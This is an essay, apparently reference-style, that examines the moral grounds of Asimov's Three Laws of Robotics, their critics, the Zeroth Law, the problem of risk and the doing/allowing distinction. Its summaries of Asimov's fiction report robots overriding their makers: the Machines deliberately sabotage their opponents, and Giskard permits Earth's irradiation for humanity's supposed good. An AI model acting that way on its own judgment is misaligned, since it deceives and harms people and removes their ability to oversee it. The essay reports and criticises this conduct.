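# The Three Laws of Robotics: Their Moral Reasons, Their Critics and How Cultures Differ on Harm

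## What the Three Laws say and how Asimov defended them

The Three Laws of Robotics are rules that the American writer Isaac Asimov (1920–1992) devised for the robots in his science fiction. All three first appeared together in "Runaround", a short story in the March 1942 issue of the magazine *Astounding Science Fiction*, and they govern nearly all the robots in the stories and novels he wrote over the following decades. In that fiction engineers build the laws into the robot's brain, and a robot cannot knowingly break them. Clause by clause, they run:

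- First Law: "A robot may not injure a human being" (the ban on injuring) "or, through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm" (the inaction clause).
- Second Law: "A robot must obey the orders given it by human beings" (the duty to obey) "except where such orders would conflict with the First Law" (its limit).
- Third Law: "A robot must protect its own existence" (self-preservation) "as long as such protection does not conflict with the First or Second Law" (its limit).

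People often treat the laws as a ready-made answer to the practical problem of how machines that choose their own actions should behave, and how to make them do so. Machine ethics is the study of this problem. It covers questions such as how much room a driverless car should leave a cyclist when leaving more means moving towards oncoming traffic. In *The Laws Of Robotics*, an episode of a podcast on human-robot interaction, Bartneck (2021) says that when he talks to journalists or policymakers about machine ethics, they frequently reply that Asimov has already solved it. He adds that hardly anyone has tried to use the laws in a robot. Decades earlier, readers kept telling the novelist Robert J. Sawyer that the laws were guiding research on artificial intelligence. Sawyer (1991), in *On Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics*, answered flatly that they were not.

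The laws are still worth taking seriously as a moral proposal because they involve distinctions that moral philosophers debate. The ban on injuring looks like a constraint, a moral rule that forbids a kind of act even when it would lead to a better outcome. Most people accept a constraint when they say that a doctor may not take a kidney from an unwilling patient, even to save somebody else. The inaction clause also requires robots to prevent harm, which raises the distinction between doing harm and allowing it. Bartneck's guest, the robot philosopher Sean Welsh, explains this distinction with two examples. A robot that pushes a child off a bridge into a deep river does harm, while a robot that walks past a drowning child because it is on an errand to buy milk allows harm. The First Law forbids both and ranks them equally.

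### Where the laws came from

In the introduction to *The Rest of the Robots* (1964), Asimov recalled that when he began writing, one of the stock plots of science fiction had people build robots that then destroyed their makers. He had grown tired of it as a reader, and as someone interested in science he resented its moral that knowledge is dangerous and brings its own punishment, which he traced to the legend of Faust. He thought people could use knowledge as a barrier against the dangers it brings. His robots would be a technology like any other, with safeguards built in, and none would "turn stupidly on his creator" merely to make the old point again. In his first robot story, published in 1940, a mechanical nursemaid called Robbie saves a little girl. Asimov assumed such safeguards in that story but did not state them.

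The Three Laws came out of a conversation on 23 December 1940, when Asimov brought an idea for a story about a telepathic robot to John W. Campbell, the editor of *Astounding*. According to Kirkus Reviews, they discussed what such a machine would involve, and Campbell proposed three rules for it: do not injure people, obey orders, and protect itself from damage. That version lacked the clause forbidding a robot to let people come to harm through inaction, which Asimov later traced to a satirical poem by Arthur Hugh Clough.

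It is a little unclear who deserves credit for the laws. Asimov credited Campbell, who replied that Asimov already had the rules in mind and only needed to state them. Their friend Randall Garrett suggested that the two had made them together, and Asimov happily adopted this account. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Laws of Robotics*, "Liar!" (May 1941), a story about a telepathic robot, has only the First Law, and the full set first appeared in "Runaround".

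Asimov was not the first to give a robot three laws. Black Gate's *The First Three Laws of Robotics* points to a William P. McGivern story of June 1941, in which a robot learns that it must be industrious, efficient and useful. These laws describe what an employer wants from a worker, and they protect nobody. Asimov also wanted robots to be useful, but he ranked safety above usefulness.

### The moral defence in "Evidence"

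Asimov's fullest moral argument for the laws is a speech in his 1946 story "Evidence". Stephen Byerley, a prosecutor, is running for mayor. Francis Quinn, a political operator, claims that nobody has ever seen Byerley eat, drink or sleep, concludes that he is a robot, and presses the company that makes robots to prove it. The company's robot psychologist, Susan Calvin, tells Quinn that the only ways to settle the matter are to look inside Byerley or to watch how he behaves. If Byerley breaks one of the laws, he is not a robot, because nobody in Asimov's world can build a robot brain without them, but obeying them all would not prove that he is one.

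Quinn asks why not, and Calvin answers that the laws are the guiding principles of "a good many of the world's ethical systems". She compares the Third Law to the instinct of self-preservation, which every human being has. The Second Law resembles the way a good human being, with a conscience and a sense of responsibility, defers to proper authority. He listens to his doctor, his boss and his government, obeys laws and follows custom, even when this interferes with his comfort or safety. The First Law matches the way a good human being loves others as himself, protects them and risks his life to save another. Calvin concludes that a man who keeps all three laws may be a robot, or "may simply be a very good man".

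Her colleague Alfred Lanning objects that a prosecutor sends people to their deaths, and that the laws make no allowance for guilt. Calvin replies that a robot would stop a madman who was about to set fire to a house with people in it. If it could stop him only by killing him, it would try hard not to, but it might still kill him and then go mad from the conflict. She adds that Byerley only brings out facts that protect society, while a jury decides on guilt, a judge passes sentence, and other people imprison or execute the prisoner. Both replies are hard to reconcile with the wording of the First Law. The first lets a robot injure one person to protect several, and the second excuses a robot's part in harming someone because other people carry out the harm.

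The end of the story shows how a robot could pass the test. A heckler dares Byerley to hit him, Byerley does, and Calvin announces that Byerley is human. She later tells him in private that a robot could hit a man without breaking the First Law if the man were really another robot.

The argument seems right about detection, since we cannot tell a robot from a decent person by conduct that the laws permit. It is weaker as a defence of the laws themselves, because the fact that a good man keeps three rules does not show that keeping them is enough to make anyone good. Someone could injure nobody, obey orders, protect himself, and still cheat at cards or break his promises when this harms no one. The novelist Greg Bear asks whether the Ten Commandments are anything more than a wordy expansion of the Three Laws. They surely are, since they forbid theft and false witness whether or not anybody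 gets hurt.

Calvin also improves on the Second Law by speaking of *proper* authority, where the law requires a robot to obey human beings in general. In a recording that Bartneck plays, Asimov has the robot obey "qualified personnel", which is closer to her version. Her speech does not explain why obedience ranks above self-preservation, because good people do not usually put obedience ahead of their own lives.

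### The knife and the Constitution

Thirty-five years later, Asimov defended the laws under his own name, with a different argument. In COMPUTE!'s *Guest Commentary* (1981), a short essay for a home-computer magazine, he declined any credit for foresight. He wrote that the laws were obvious from the start, that everyone was already dimly aware of them, and that he had only put them into brief sentences. He argued that they apply to every tool that people use.

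Asimov's example is a knife. It must be safe to use, because nobody would use one that took off the user's fingers, so it has a handle. It must do its job, so it has a sharp edge, as long as the edge is safe. And it must hold together while it cuts, so the maker chooses a tough material, as long as the toughness doesn't interfere with safety or effectiveness. Asimov then applies the same pattern to the United States Constitution. The delegates of 1787 wanted a document that would not subject Americans to tyranny, would be flexible enough to respond to their needs, and would last, with amendments, into new times. He also applies it to diet, exercise and work. When people asked him whether his laws would govern robots, he said yes, because they are "the only way in which rational human beings can deal with robots". He ends the essay with the sad reminder that human beings are not always rational.

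Unlike Calvin's argument, this one depends on what people want from the things they use, not on whether a robot has a conscience, and it also puts the requirements in order. Each requirement in the knife example comes with a proviso that protects the ones above it, as in the laws.

But the analogy supports less than Asimov concluded from it. A knife's handle protects the person holding it but not anyone the knife is used against, whereas the First Law protects everybody, including people the robot's owner wants to hurt. The Constitution is a better example, since a safe constitution protects the governed from those who govern. The inaction clause has no counterpart in tools, because a knife is not defective if it fails to prevent harm. The order of priority is also doubtful for real tools, because any edge that can slice meat can slice a finger, and cooks accept that risk in order to cut.

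The comparison with tools also raises the question of whom the rules address. The rules for knives apply to the cutler, not to the knife. If the parallel holds, the Three Laws are a standard for manufacturers, and it remains open whether giving the machine three ranked commands to reason from is the way to meet that standard. The essay shows that a robot ought to be safe, useful and durable, which is a much smaller claim than that the Laws are "the only way".

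### A good man or a good product

Asimov seems to have regarded the two defences as compatible, and in many cases they are. A robot that holds a ladder steady is both considerate and well designed. But the defences place responsibility differently when something goes wrong. Suppose a kitchen robot scalds a guest. In Calvin's defence, the robot is a moral agent, a being that can act for reasons and answer for what it does, so we would naturally ask what it knew and why it poured. In the COMPUTE! defence, the robot is a product, so we would question the maker, who should have fitted a better guard.

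The two pictures also differ on what people owe the robot. A being has moral standing if others must count its interests for its own sake. Kicking a dog wrongs the dog, while kicking a bicycle wrongs at most its owner. If robots resemble very good people, it is hard to see why they should lack this standing, and a life of unconditional service then seems to wrong them. If they resemble knives, service does them no wrong, but then they can't be "essentially decent", as Calvin tells Byerley they are. Asimov did not settle the matter. Googe (2017), in a master's thesis on Asimov's robots, finds him unclear about whether they are persons. But Clarke, an information-technology scholar, observes that the laws themselves appear to ensure that humans continue to rule over robots.

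Welsh sensibly frames the choice as one between a robot servant and a robot citizen, and he thinks people are not ready for the citizen yet. A defender of the laws should not take only the convenient half of each picture. Calvin's comparison of a robot to a good man supports a duty to rescue strangers, and the comparison to a knife supports doing so on command, whatever harm the robot suffers. Combining the two without further argument gives the robot heavy moral duties and no claims of its own.

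### Self-preservation and its low rank

The strain is clearest in the Third Law. In Bartneck's recording, Asimov justifies this law by calling a robot "an expensive piece of equipment", then says it must "cheerfully go into self-destruction" if an order or a human life requires it. In "Runaround", the makers of the robot Speedy strengthened his Third Law for the same commercial reason, because he cost as much as a battleship. As a result, a casually worded order leaves him circling a danger he can neither approach nor abandon.

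Calvin's moral version is weak on the Third Law. She bases the other two laws on what *good* people do, but the Third on an instinct that everybody has, which does not make self-preservation a duty. Some moralists do hold that people have a duty to preserve themselves, and Kant condemned suicide on that ground. But a duty that rests on a person's worth would not lapse whenever a stranger gave an order, as the robot's does. The product reading fits the Third Law far better. Welsh's remarks help explain why a machine needs such a rule. People learn through their nerves to avoid hot objects without being told, but robots have no equivalent.

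The Third Law ranks last because a robot that put its survival first could refuse dangerous work or save itself at a person's expense. Asimov returned to this worry late in life in "Robot Dreams", in which a robot dreams that the first two laws are gone and that the Third reads only that a robot must protect its own existence.

Any order overrides the Third Law, however frivolous. A passer-by could tell a robot to walk off a bridge, and the Third Law would give it no ground to refuse. Asimov exploited this weakness in "The Bicentennial Man". Owners should find it as troubling as philosophers do, since anyone could order their expensive equipment to destroy itself. Restricting orders to qualified personnel would protect the owner but do little for a robot with moral standing, because the Third Law obliges the robot to protect itself and puts no duty on human beings to spare it.

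### What the stories can show

Asimov knew about such problems and used them in his fiction. Clarke, in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, calls the laws primarily a literary device, with enough ambiguity and apparent inconsistency to supply the conflicts for a great many stories. AMNH's *Revisiting Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics* notes that the story that first stated the laws in full also introduced the unintended consequences of a clash between them.

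A writer who needs a plot will choose cases where the rules fail, so the number of failures in the stories is not evidence of how often a real machine would fail. The successes are not evidence either, since Asimov simply stipulated that his robots' brains contain the laws. But a story can describe a situation exactly enough for readers to see that the wording of the laws does not settle it. In Bartneck's example from *The Naked Sun*, one robot puts poison on an arrow without knowing that it is poison, and another hands the arrow to a boy without knowing that it is poisoned. Neither has knowingly injured anyone. Without believing anything about how robots work, a reader can learn from this that a ban on injuring needs to specify what the robot must know.

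Asimov's stories are much less help with the engineering, because they take for granted that robots can be made to follow the Laws. In a 2004 essay quoted by Inside Science, Michael Anissimov of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence doubted that it would be straightforward to turn a set of statements "into a mind that follows or believes in those statements".

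## The ban on injuring people

Taken by itself, the first half of the First Law is a constraint. Tarsney (2018), in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, gives a simple test: a constraint forbids an act even when doing it once would prevent several later acts of the same kind. A theory that counts only results would permit the act, because one injury is better than five. But a robot bound only by the ban could not break a bystander's arm, even if this were the only way to prevent five more broken arms.

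The full First Law is less clear, because its inaction clause also forbids the robot to let the five get hurt. The advanced robots in Asimov's novel *The Robots of Dawn* resolve such conflicts by working out which action does less harm. Once a robot may do that, the ban no longer strictly rules out injuring someone, so a defender of the ban has to explain why it should hold even when breaking it would do less harm.

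### Reasons for a firm ban

One explanation for the ban is that people have rights. A right is a claim that a person holds against others, and it still holds when somebody else would gain from ignoring it. This reason carries over to machines quite easily because it starts from the person who would get hurt, and a broken arm hurts just as much when a machine breaks it. It binds a robot's makers and owners even if the robot itself cannot violate a right. Someone might argue that only a being with duties can do so, since a falling branch that kills a walker does him no wrong. But a person who sends out a machine knowing that it will break arms violates the right himself.

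Kant's ban on using people is harder to transfer to robots. In *Autonomous Military Robotics*, Lin, Abney and Bekey (2008) discuss his principle that we must treat humanity always as an end and "never merely as a means". This only partly matches a ban on injuring people, because a careless driver who hits a cyclist injures him without using him, and a swindler uses his victim without physically injuring him. Kant was also concerned with the intention behind an act. Lin and colleagues observe that military robots would choose only the means to goals that somebody else had set, so for a Kantian all questions about the robots' ethics would become questions about their commander's. If that is right, Kant's principle gives the commander, but not the robot, a reason to avoid using people through the robot.

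Rule-consequentialism is the view that we should follow whichever rules would have the best results if people generally accepted them. It favours firm rules where agents judge badly, because an agent that asks each time whether an injury would be worth it will sometimes get the answer wrong or be talked into the wrong one. Lin and colleagues warn that a robot may not finish calculating the consequences of every option before it has to act. The roboticist Benjamin Kuipers, in Robohub's *Beyond Asimov* (2016), recommends simple rules for moments such as a child running into traffic. The case for firm rules is stronger when robots are identical, because they would all repeat the same misjudgement.

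This last argument seems the best reason for giving the rule to the machine itself, but the case for a fixed rule weakens as robots get better at judging. Kuipers allows that they may someday deliberate carefully in milliseconds. The argument also supports a ban only if it includes any exceptions that would improve its results.

### The exceptions people make

Human morality has several exceptions. Most people think that a woman may injure a man who is trying to kill her if nothing milder will stop him, and that a bystander may do so on her behalf. They expect police officers to use some force in making arrests. Many also hold that soldiers fighting a just war may kill enemy soldiers, including some who pose no threat to them at that moment. (Surgery looks like another exception, but it depends on consent and on what counts as harm.)

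The First Law has none of these exceptions, because it protects every human being, guilty or innocent. A robot constable could not twist a knife out of an attacker's hand if this would sprain his wrist. Defenders of rights usually say that the attacker has temporarily lost his right not to be subjected to the force needed to stop him. If so, the robot's restraint protects no right of his and leaves the victim in danger. Susan Calvin conceded in "Evidence" that a robot might kill a madman to save the people in a house.

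Common opinion mostly supports the ban when breaking it would mean sacrificing an innocent person to save others. Lin and colleagues recall a standard objection to utilitarianism, the theory that we should always bring about the greatest total good, which is that it could require the authorities to execute an innocent person to prevent a deadly riot. A robot that kept the ban would refuse to do this. People disagree more when an enormous number of lives is at stake. Absolutists hold that we may never break a moral constraint, while moderates hold that we may when enough is at stake.

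### The military objection

Critics of the Three Laws often point out that armies want robots that can injure people. Sawyer argued in his 1991 essay that the military pays for much of the research on robots and artificial intelligence and wants ways to harm people on "the other side". He expected no better from business, since the tobacco, car and nuclear industries had all resisted safeguards imposed from outside and none had accepted an absolute rule against harming people. Sawyer (2007) added another case in *Robot Ethics*, an editorial for the journal *Science*. On 1 September 2007, the operators of an American drone used it to bomb two people who appeared to be planting explosives near Qayyarah, in Iraq, an attack that a drone obeying the First Law would have had to refuse to carry out.

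Singer (2009) says in *Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics Are Wrong* that nobody arms a drone with a missile to keep people from harm, and that harming them "is the very point". Lin and colleagues likewise call the laws "simply inapplicable to the military context", because commanders will probably ask autonomous robots to use lethal force.

These are good reasons to expect that armies will not adopt the ban, but they don't show that armies would be right to reject it. A pacifist could accept Sawyer's account and conclude that armies should stop buying such machines. The objection counts against the ban as a moral rule only if some killing in war is justified and it is acceptable for a robot to do it. Governments tend to assume both, and even a set of British principles against robots built mainly to kill makes an exception for national security.

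A defender of the ban can reply that a machine needs fewer exceptions than a person does. A soldier is allowed to shoot an attacker partly because he has his own life to defend, but a robot has no life to defend. Lin and colleagues say that self-preservation may matter less for a robot than for a human soldier, and Singer notes that people often send robots on dangerous missions because robots are expendable. Lin and colleagues also ask whether an unmanned aircraft could ever be justified in shooting down a friendly aircraft, and perhaps killing its pilot, to get home safely, and the defender's argument implies that it could not.

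The reply also narrows the exception for defending others. Force is justified only when nothing milder would work, and a robot that can risk being shot has milder options than a frightened police officer. It can shield the victim, or hold on to the gunman while he shoots it. But it could stop some attackers only by hurting them, such as a gunner shelling a town from miles away. The reply therefore removes the exception for self-defence but only narrows the others.

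Some engineers have instead worked on building exceptions into the ban. In *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, Schneier quotes a report proposing robots that would obey the laws of war and behave more ethically than human soldiers. According to the report's conclusion, it is too early to tell whether this will succeed.

### The Zeroth Law

Asimov returned to the question of sacrifice in "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), which Deseret News (2026) summarises. The story is set in 2052, when supercomputers called the Machines run the world economy and have ended famine and unemployment. Then they appear to make small mistakes. Calvin works out that the mistakes are deliberate and that certain opponents of the Machines lose their positions as a result. Kuipers explains in his Robohub article that the Machines have come to read the First Law as protecting humanity as a whole instead of each human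 being.

In the novel *Robots and Empire* (1985), the robot Daneel turns this reading into a rule above the other three, the Zeroth Law: a robot may not harm humanity or, through inaction, allow humanity to come to harm. His companion Giskard is the first to act on it. He allows a plot that will slowly make the Earth radioactive, because he believes it will drive people to settle the galaxy and leave humanity better off. He can't be certain, and the uncertainty destroys his brain.

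The Zeroth Law permits a robot to injure one person, or many, for the sake of humanity. Most moderates would also kill one person to save the species, but they compare the size of the harms, whereas the Zeroth Law as written ranks any harm to humanity above any harm to a person. A stricter version had appeared by accident in Jacques Brécard's 1956 French translation of *The Caves of Steel*. It allows a robot to harm a human being only if the robot can *prove* that humanity would benefit in the end, which Giskard could not have done.

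Lin and colleagues ask how a robot could tell when a threat to all humanity exists. In *Foundation and Earth* (1986), Daneel admits that he and other robots never solved this problem. He says one can estimate an injury to a person, but "Humanity is an abstraction", and in practice the robots could never decide what harmed it.

The Zeroth Law would be easier to defend if it covered only plain cases of harm to humanity, such as a plague that would kill everyone. Giskard's decision, however, depended on a forecast covering centuries. In such cases, the law loosens the ban where the rule-consequentialist reason for keeping it firm is strongest. That reason applies most strongly when agents judge badly, and Daneel's admission implies that harm to humanity is among the things robots judge worst.

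### Injury and risk

A robot also has to deal with uncertainty about ordinary injuries. If it carries soup across a room, it might trip over a toddler. When a military robot decides whether to fire, Lin and colleagues say, it will have to rely on probabilities, because certainty is impossible. (Nick Bostrom has raised the matching problem about how much risk a robot must *prevent*.)

Telling the robot to choose whatever will in fact turn out best doesn't help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates this with a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson. A doctor has three drugs for a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it completely. One of drugs B and C will cure it and the other will kill the patient, but the doctor cannot tell which is which. She should surely prescribe A, although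 one of the other two would certainly turn out better.

An absolute ban therefore has to say how much risk it allows. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three possible answers:

- The ban could forbid any act with some chance of causing an injury. The robot could then hardly do anything.
- It could forbid only acts that are certain to cause an injury. Almost nothing is certain, so the ban would almost never apply, and a robot could accept a 99 per cent chance of killing someone if the benefits were large enough.
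- It could set a limit. Below the limit, good enough consequences may justify the act, and above it nothing can.

Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, argued that the limit leads to a paradox, even though it looks like the sensible answer. In their example, as Tarsney retells it, two skiers are heading down a mountain on different paths. Each will set off an avalanche that kills a different group of ten people unless you shoot that skier. You believe you ought to kill a skier who is doing this on purpose but must never kill one who is doing it innocently, and you can't be sure whether either skier is acting on purpose.

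Suppose the limit is 1 per cent and each skier independently has a 0.6 per cent chance of being innocent. Each shot is then within the limit. But the chance that both skiers are guilty is 0.994 × 0.994, or about 98.8 per cent, so shooting both carries about a 1.2 per cent chance of killing at least one innocent person, which the rule forbids.

This is strange because neither shot affects the other. Huemer contrasts the case with a bomb that an officer can defuse by cutting either the red wire or the blue one, but that explodes if she cuts both. That case isn't paradoxical, because cutting one wire changes what cutting the other will do. The problem also grows quickly for a machine that acts all day. A robot that performs a hundred independent acts, each with a 0.6 per cent chance of injuring somebody, has about a 45 per cent chance of injuring at least one person.

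One reply is to apply the limit to the robot's running total of risk, so that the second shot becomes wrong because of the first. Huemer answers that any legal system that tries millions of people will almost certainly punish some who are innocent, however careful each jury is. If each juror kept a personal total instead, a juror who had once convicted someone with a 4 per cent chance of innocence might need stronger proof in the next trial than the juror sitting beside him. Likewise, a new robot could carry the soup, while an identical one with a long record of service could not.

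Aboodi and two co-authors argue in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* (2008) that the limit can be defended if the constraint rests on what each individual may object to. Neither skier can complain of more than a 0.6 per cent risk of being wrongly killed, so shooting both is permissible. This fits the First Law well, since the law forbids injuring "a human being" and does not mention totals.

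Huemer argues that the same idea can forbid an act that might kill one innocent person but allow one that kills a million. Suppose the limit is 10 per cent and a soldier can end a war in two ways, each of which would save far more lives than it took. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being an innocent non-combatant. Or he can have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. Each inhabitant of the ten cities faces only a 10 per cent risk, so the rule forbids the shooting but allows the destruction of the city. One could add a second rule against acts that are nearly certain to kill somebody, but "nearly certain" would need its own limit, and the same problem could arise there.

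Tarsney instead judges each choice separately, without adding up the risks, so both shots are permissible. He also argues that, in the simplest cases, it is irrational to take the risky option if the chance of breaking the constraint is 50 per cent or more. He concedes that this limit is too lax for grave matters, since a judge should still worry about a 49 per cent chance of punishing an innocent person.

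Tarsney's own hardest case counts against any absolute ban. Suppose it is permissible to take a 1 per cent risk of killing an innocent person in order to save ten others. A thousand people may then each take that risk, or one person may take it a thousand times, although the chance that at least one innocent person dies is about 99.996 per cent. It seems to make no difference if one person takes all the risks at once by pressing a single button, or if the risks are linked so that exactly ten innocent people are sure to die. That person has then knowingly killed ten people to save ten thousand, which an absolute ban forbids. Tarsney thinks an absolutist should reject the step from a thousand choices to one, but he admits that this has a drawback.

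Huemer would no longer treat the ban as absolute. If the certainty of injuring someone counts against an act with a very large but finite weight, a 0.6 per cent chance of the same injury counts with 0.6 per cent of that weight. Two such risks count twice as much as one, and no paradox arises. Kuipers notes that Asimov's early stories treat the laws as forces of varying strength, which is close to this view. Tarsney complains that such weighing loses most of what made constraints distinctive. That seems too strong, because an injury that the robot inflicts can weigh more than five that it merely prevents, and the ban then still passes his test. But weighing does mean that a large enough benefit could justify an injury, which Asimov's wording rules out.

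### What the robot must know

Even a generous limit on risk helps only if the robot has some idea of the danger. In *The Naked Sun* (1957), the novel with the poisoned arrow, the detective Elijah Baley says that an accurate First Law would forbid a robot to do anything that, *to its knowledge*, will harm a human being. We excuse people for ignorance in the same way, as when a postman unknowingly delivers a letter bomb.

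But a murderer can exploit the condition by splitting the job up so that no robot knows enough to refuse. In Lin and colleagues' example, one robot puts down the dynamite, another attaches the cord and a third lights it. Baley also imagines a warship that carries no people and is run by a robot brain, which assumes every other ship is unmanned too. It could kill whole crews without knowingly injuring anyone.

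One remedy is to make robots refuse when they merely suspect harm. This would catch some murderers but also cause many false alarms. Lin and colleagues ask how a robot could tell that a medic holding a knife over a wounded soldier is not about to attack him. A careful murderer could still divide the work so finely that each robot, on the evidence it has, correctly judges the chance of injury to be below any useful limit. Makers could require robots to tell one another what they had been asked to do, which would make them harder to fool. The murderer himself knows what the cord is for, and he violates the victim's right not to be killed however many robots he uses.

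## The duty not to stand by

A robot forbidden only to injure people could let a child drown. The inaction clause rules this out. It was inspired by Arthur Hugh Clough's poem "The Latest Decalogue", a satire on respectable people who keep the letter of the Ten Commandments and ignore the spirit. Clough's version of the commandment against killing reads: "Thou shalt not kill; but need'st not strive / Officiously to keep alive." He expected readers to despise anyone who thought that was enough. Doctors have since quoted the couplet in earnest, as advice against prolonging a patient's death. It can be read this way because "officiously" suggests that some efforts to save people are unwelcome.

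The First Law's inaction clause covers harm from any source, including illness, accidents and the victim's own choices, and it sets no limit on what the robot must do to prevent that harm.

### With the clause and without it

In "Little Lost Robot", a 1947 story that Asimov reprinted in *I, Robot* (1950), physicists on a space station sometimes have to step into a field of gamma rays. A man can safely stay in one for half an hour, but the nearest robot always rushes in to drag him out. If the field is weak, the robot succeeds, and work stops until somebody clears the robots away. A stronger field destroys the robot's brain before the robot can reach him. When the staff object, the robots answer that the man might forget the time and stay for an hour. Ordering them to keep out doesn't help, because obedience ranks below human safety.

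The robots have a point, since people do lose track of time and the First Law makes no exception for small risks. But a robot outside the field could watch the clock and call the man out when his half hour was nearly up. That would protect him better than a rescuer that burns out on the way, so some of the waste comes from poor judgement. The rest comes from the clause itself, which would require even a sensible robot to interrupt the man at once if this lowered his risk at all.

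The government running the station therefore orders a few robots whose First Law reads only "No robot may harm a human being." Susan Calvin explains how one of them could kill a man. It could drop a heavy weight towards him without expecting harm, because it knows it is quick enough to catch the weight. It could then decide not to catch it. The weight would kill him, but the robot would only have failed to act, which the shortened law allows.

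The loophole exists only if letting the weight land does not count as harming the man, and this is doubtful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes a similar case, in which a woman poisons a teapot in the morning and can still warn the man who will drink from it in the afternoon. The philosopher Nathan Hanna places her failure to warn him between doing harm and merely allowing it. She must warn him even if she could save five strangers from drowning instead, which would be odd if she were merely allowing his death. But she may not drive over an unconscious man who is blocking the only road, even to warn five people who are about to drink the tea.

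This suggests a much narrower fix than the inaction clause, a duty to prevent any harm that would follow from the robot's own earlier actions. A robot with this duty would catch the weight and let the physicists work. It would also walk past the drowning child, so the case for the full clause has to rest on people the robot has not endangered.

The story adds a complication about self-sacrifice. One of the altered robots has hidden among 62 normal ones. To find it, Calvin drops a weight towards a man in a chair, and a force beam knocks the weight aside at the last moment. All 63 robots leap forward in all ten trials, although the normal ones must soon know that the man is safe. Calvin then tells them that deadly electric cables lie in the way, and none of them moves. A normal robot explains that it would have died before reaching the man, and that if it survived, it might save somebody else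 one day.

The first of these reasons is sound, because nobody has a duty to die in a rescue that cannot succeed. The second could excuse too much. A durable robot will probably meet many people in danger over its working life, so it could nearly always find a reason to avoid a risky rescue now, and the inaction clause would then protect the robot better than the Third Law does.

### Is allowing harm as bad as doing it?

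The best-known argument for a duty to rescue comes from the philosopher Peter Singer (not the Singer who wrote about armed drones). In a 1972 essay on famine, he imagined walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. Nearly everyone agrees that you must wade in, even though it would muddy your clothes. Singer explained this by the principle that we ought to prevent something very bad if we can do so without giving up anything of comparable moral importance. He concluded that people in rich countries should give far more to famine relief, since a child's distance from us makes no moral difference.

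The example of the child drowning in a pond supports some kind of inaction clause, but it doesn't show that the clause should rank equally with the ban on injuring people. Someone can believe that you must pull the child out and still think that pushing him in would be much worse than failing to pull him out.

James Rachels argued that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. He compared two men who each want a young cousin dead. Smith drowns his cousin in the bath. Jones comes in to do the same, finds his cousin already unconscious under the water, and leaves him to drown. Rachels thought Jones was no better than Smith.

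Several philosophers dispute Rachels's conclusion. Frances Kamm imagines that the boy could be brought back to life, but only if one of the men died. She thinks it would be permissible to kill Smith for this purpose but not Jones. Even Shelly Kagan, a leading critic of the distinction, rejects Rachels's inference, because a factor can matter in some settings without mattering in all of them.

Warren Quinn's reply seems the most useful for robots. He held that doing harm needs a stronger justification than allowing it. *Unjustified* cases of each could still be equally bad. For example, the police need less reason to enter your home without permission than a neighbour does, but an unjustified police raid is no better than an unjustified break-in. Smith and Jones have no justification, so comparing them doesn't show how much justification each act would need, which a robot has to know when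 it must choose between people.

Defenders of the distinction between doing and allowing harm still have to say where the line runs. Philippa Foot pointed out that an actor can spoil a play by staying at home, so she drew the line by looking at the sequence of events that leads to the harm rather than at whether someone moved. People do harm if they start such a sequence, or keep it going when it would have stopped. They allow harm if they fail to stop it, or remove something that would have stopped it. She tied this distinction to rights, arguing that our rights against interference are generally stronger than our rights to help.

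Kagan doubts that any line between doing and allowing harm both fits our judgements and matters morally. One proposal is that you merely allow a harm if it would have happened even if you had never existed. This works for a stranger who drowns while you watch. But imagine a king who refuses food to his penniless younger brother, who then starves. Had the king never existed, the brother would have inherited the throne and eaten well, so the test implies that the king kills his brother, when he plainly lets him starve. If we instead consider whether the harm would have happened had you *behaved* differently, watching someone drown also counts as doing harm, so the test no longer distinguishes doing harm from allowing it.

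Fiona Woollard offers the fullest answer. Like Foot, she looks at the sequence leading to the harm and asks whether the agent's behaviour is part of it or only a background condition. In her view, this matters because a person's body and possessions are really hers only if others may not damage them and other people's needs do not automatically settle how she must use them. The first condition requires a rule against doing harm, and the second requires a permission to allow it.

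Removing a barrier to harm is harder to classify as doing harm or allowing it. If a man jumps from a burning building and his enemy pulls away the firefighters' net, the enemy surely kills him. If a doctor takes one patient off a respirator to save five others, most people think she lets him die. Jeff McMahan argues that the cases differ because the doctor withdraws help that she herself was still providing, while the enemy removes somebody else's. The First Law as written forbids both doing and allowing harm, so a robot can follow it without telling them apart. But anyone who weakens the inaction clause and keeps the ban on injury firm will have to decide whether a robot that lets go of a ladder someone is climbing injures that person or only allows the harm.

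The law's equal ranking of doing and allowing harm causes trouble even without such cases. Most people think that a bystander may divert a runaway trolley from a track with five people on it to a track with one. Derek Parfit took this to show that it doesn't matter whom a threat was first heading for. Kamm replies by putting five people on each track. If doing and allowing were on a par, the bystander could choose either, but she clearly must leave the trolley alone. The ordinary distinction between doing and allowing settles this case, but a robot under the First Law would have no reason to leave the trolley alone, since either choice ends with five deaths that the law forbids.

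### A robot's excuse for walking past

Most moralities limit the duty to rescue by how much it demands of the rescuer. Someone who sees a child drowning in a pond must wade in, even if it ruins their shoes, but they need not devote their life to looking for people to rescue. Some countries make easy rescue a legal duty, while others leave it to conscience. In 3:16 AM's *On Doing and Allowing Harm*, Woollard says she has a good moral reason to run a marathon for a life-saving charity, which might also make her healthier and happier. Still, nobody is entitled to demand that she justify staying at home.

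A robot seems unable to use this excuse, at least if it lacks moral standing, because it has no career or family to protect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kamm makes a similar distinction. Victim-based reasons for the ban apply fully to machines, but reasons based on the agent's own point of view may not apply to something without experiences. On this view, the robot is still bound by the ban but loses the permission to stand by.

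That seems right about the robot's own sacrifices, but rescues also burden other people. Suppose a robot is carrying heart pills to an old man who lives alone. If it must stop for every stranger who might trip on the pavement, his use of his own robot depends on strangers' needs. Woollard's permission exists to prevent that kind of imposition. We could fairly ask him to wait for his pills while the robot pulls a child from a pond, but not to give it up for good because strangers always need it more. The robot's duty to rescue is therefore still limited by the burden on the people it serves. These limits are looser than those on a human rescuer because no person has to carry out the rescue.

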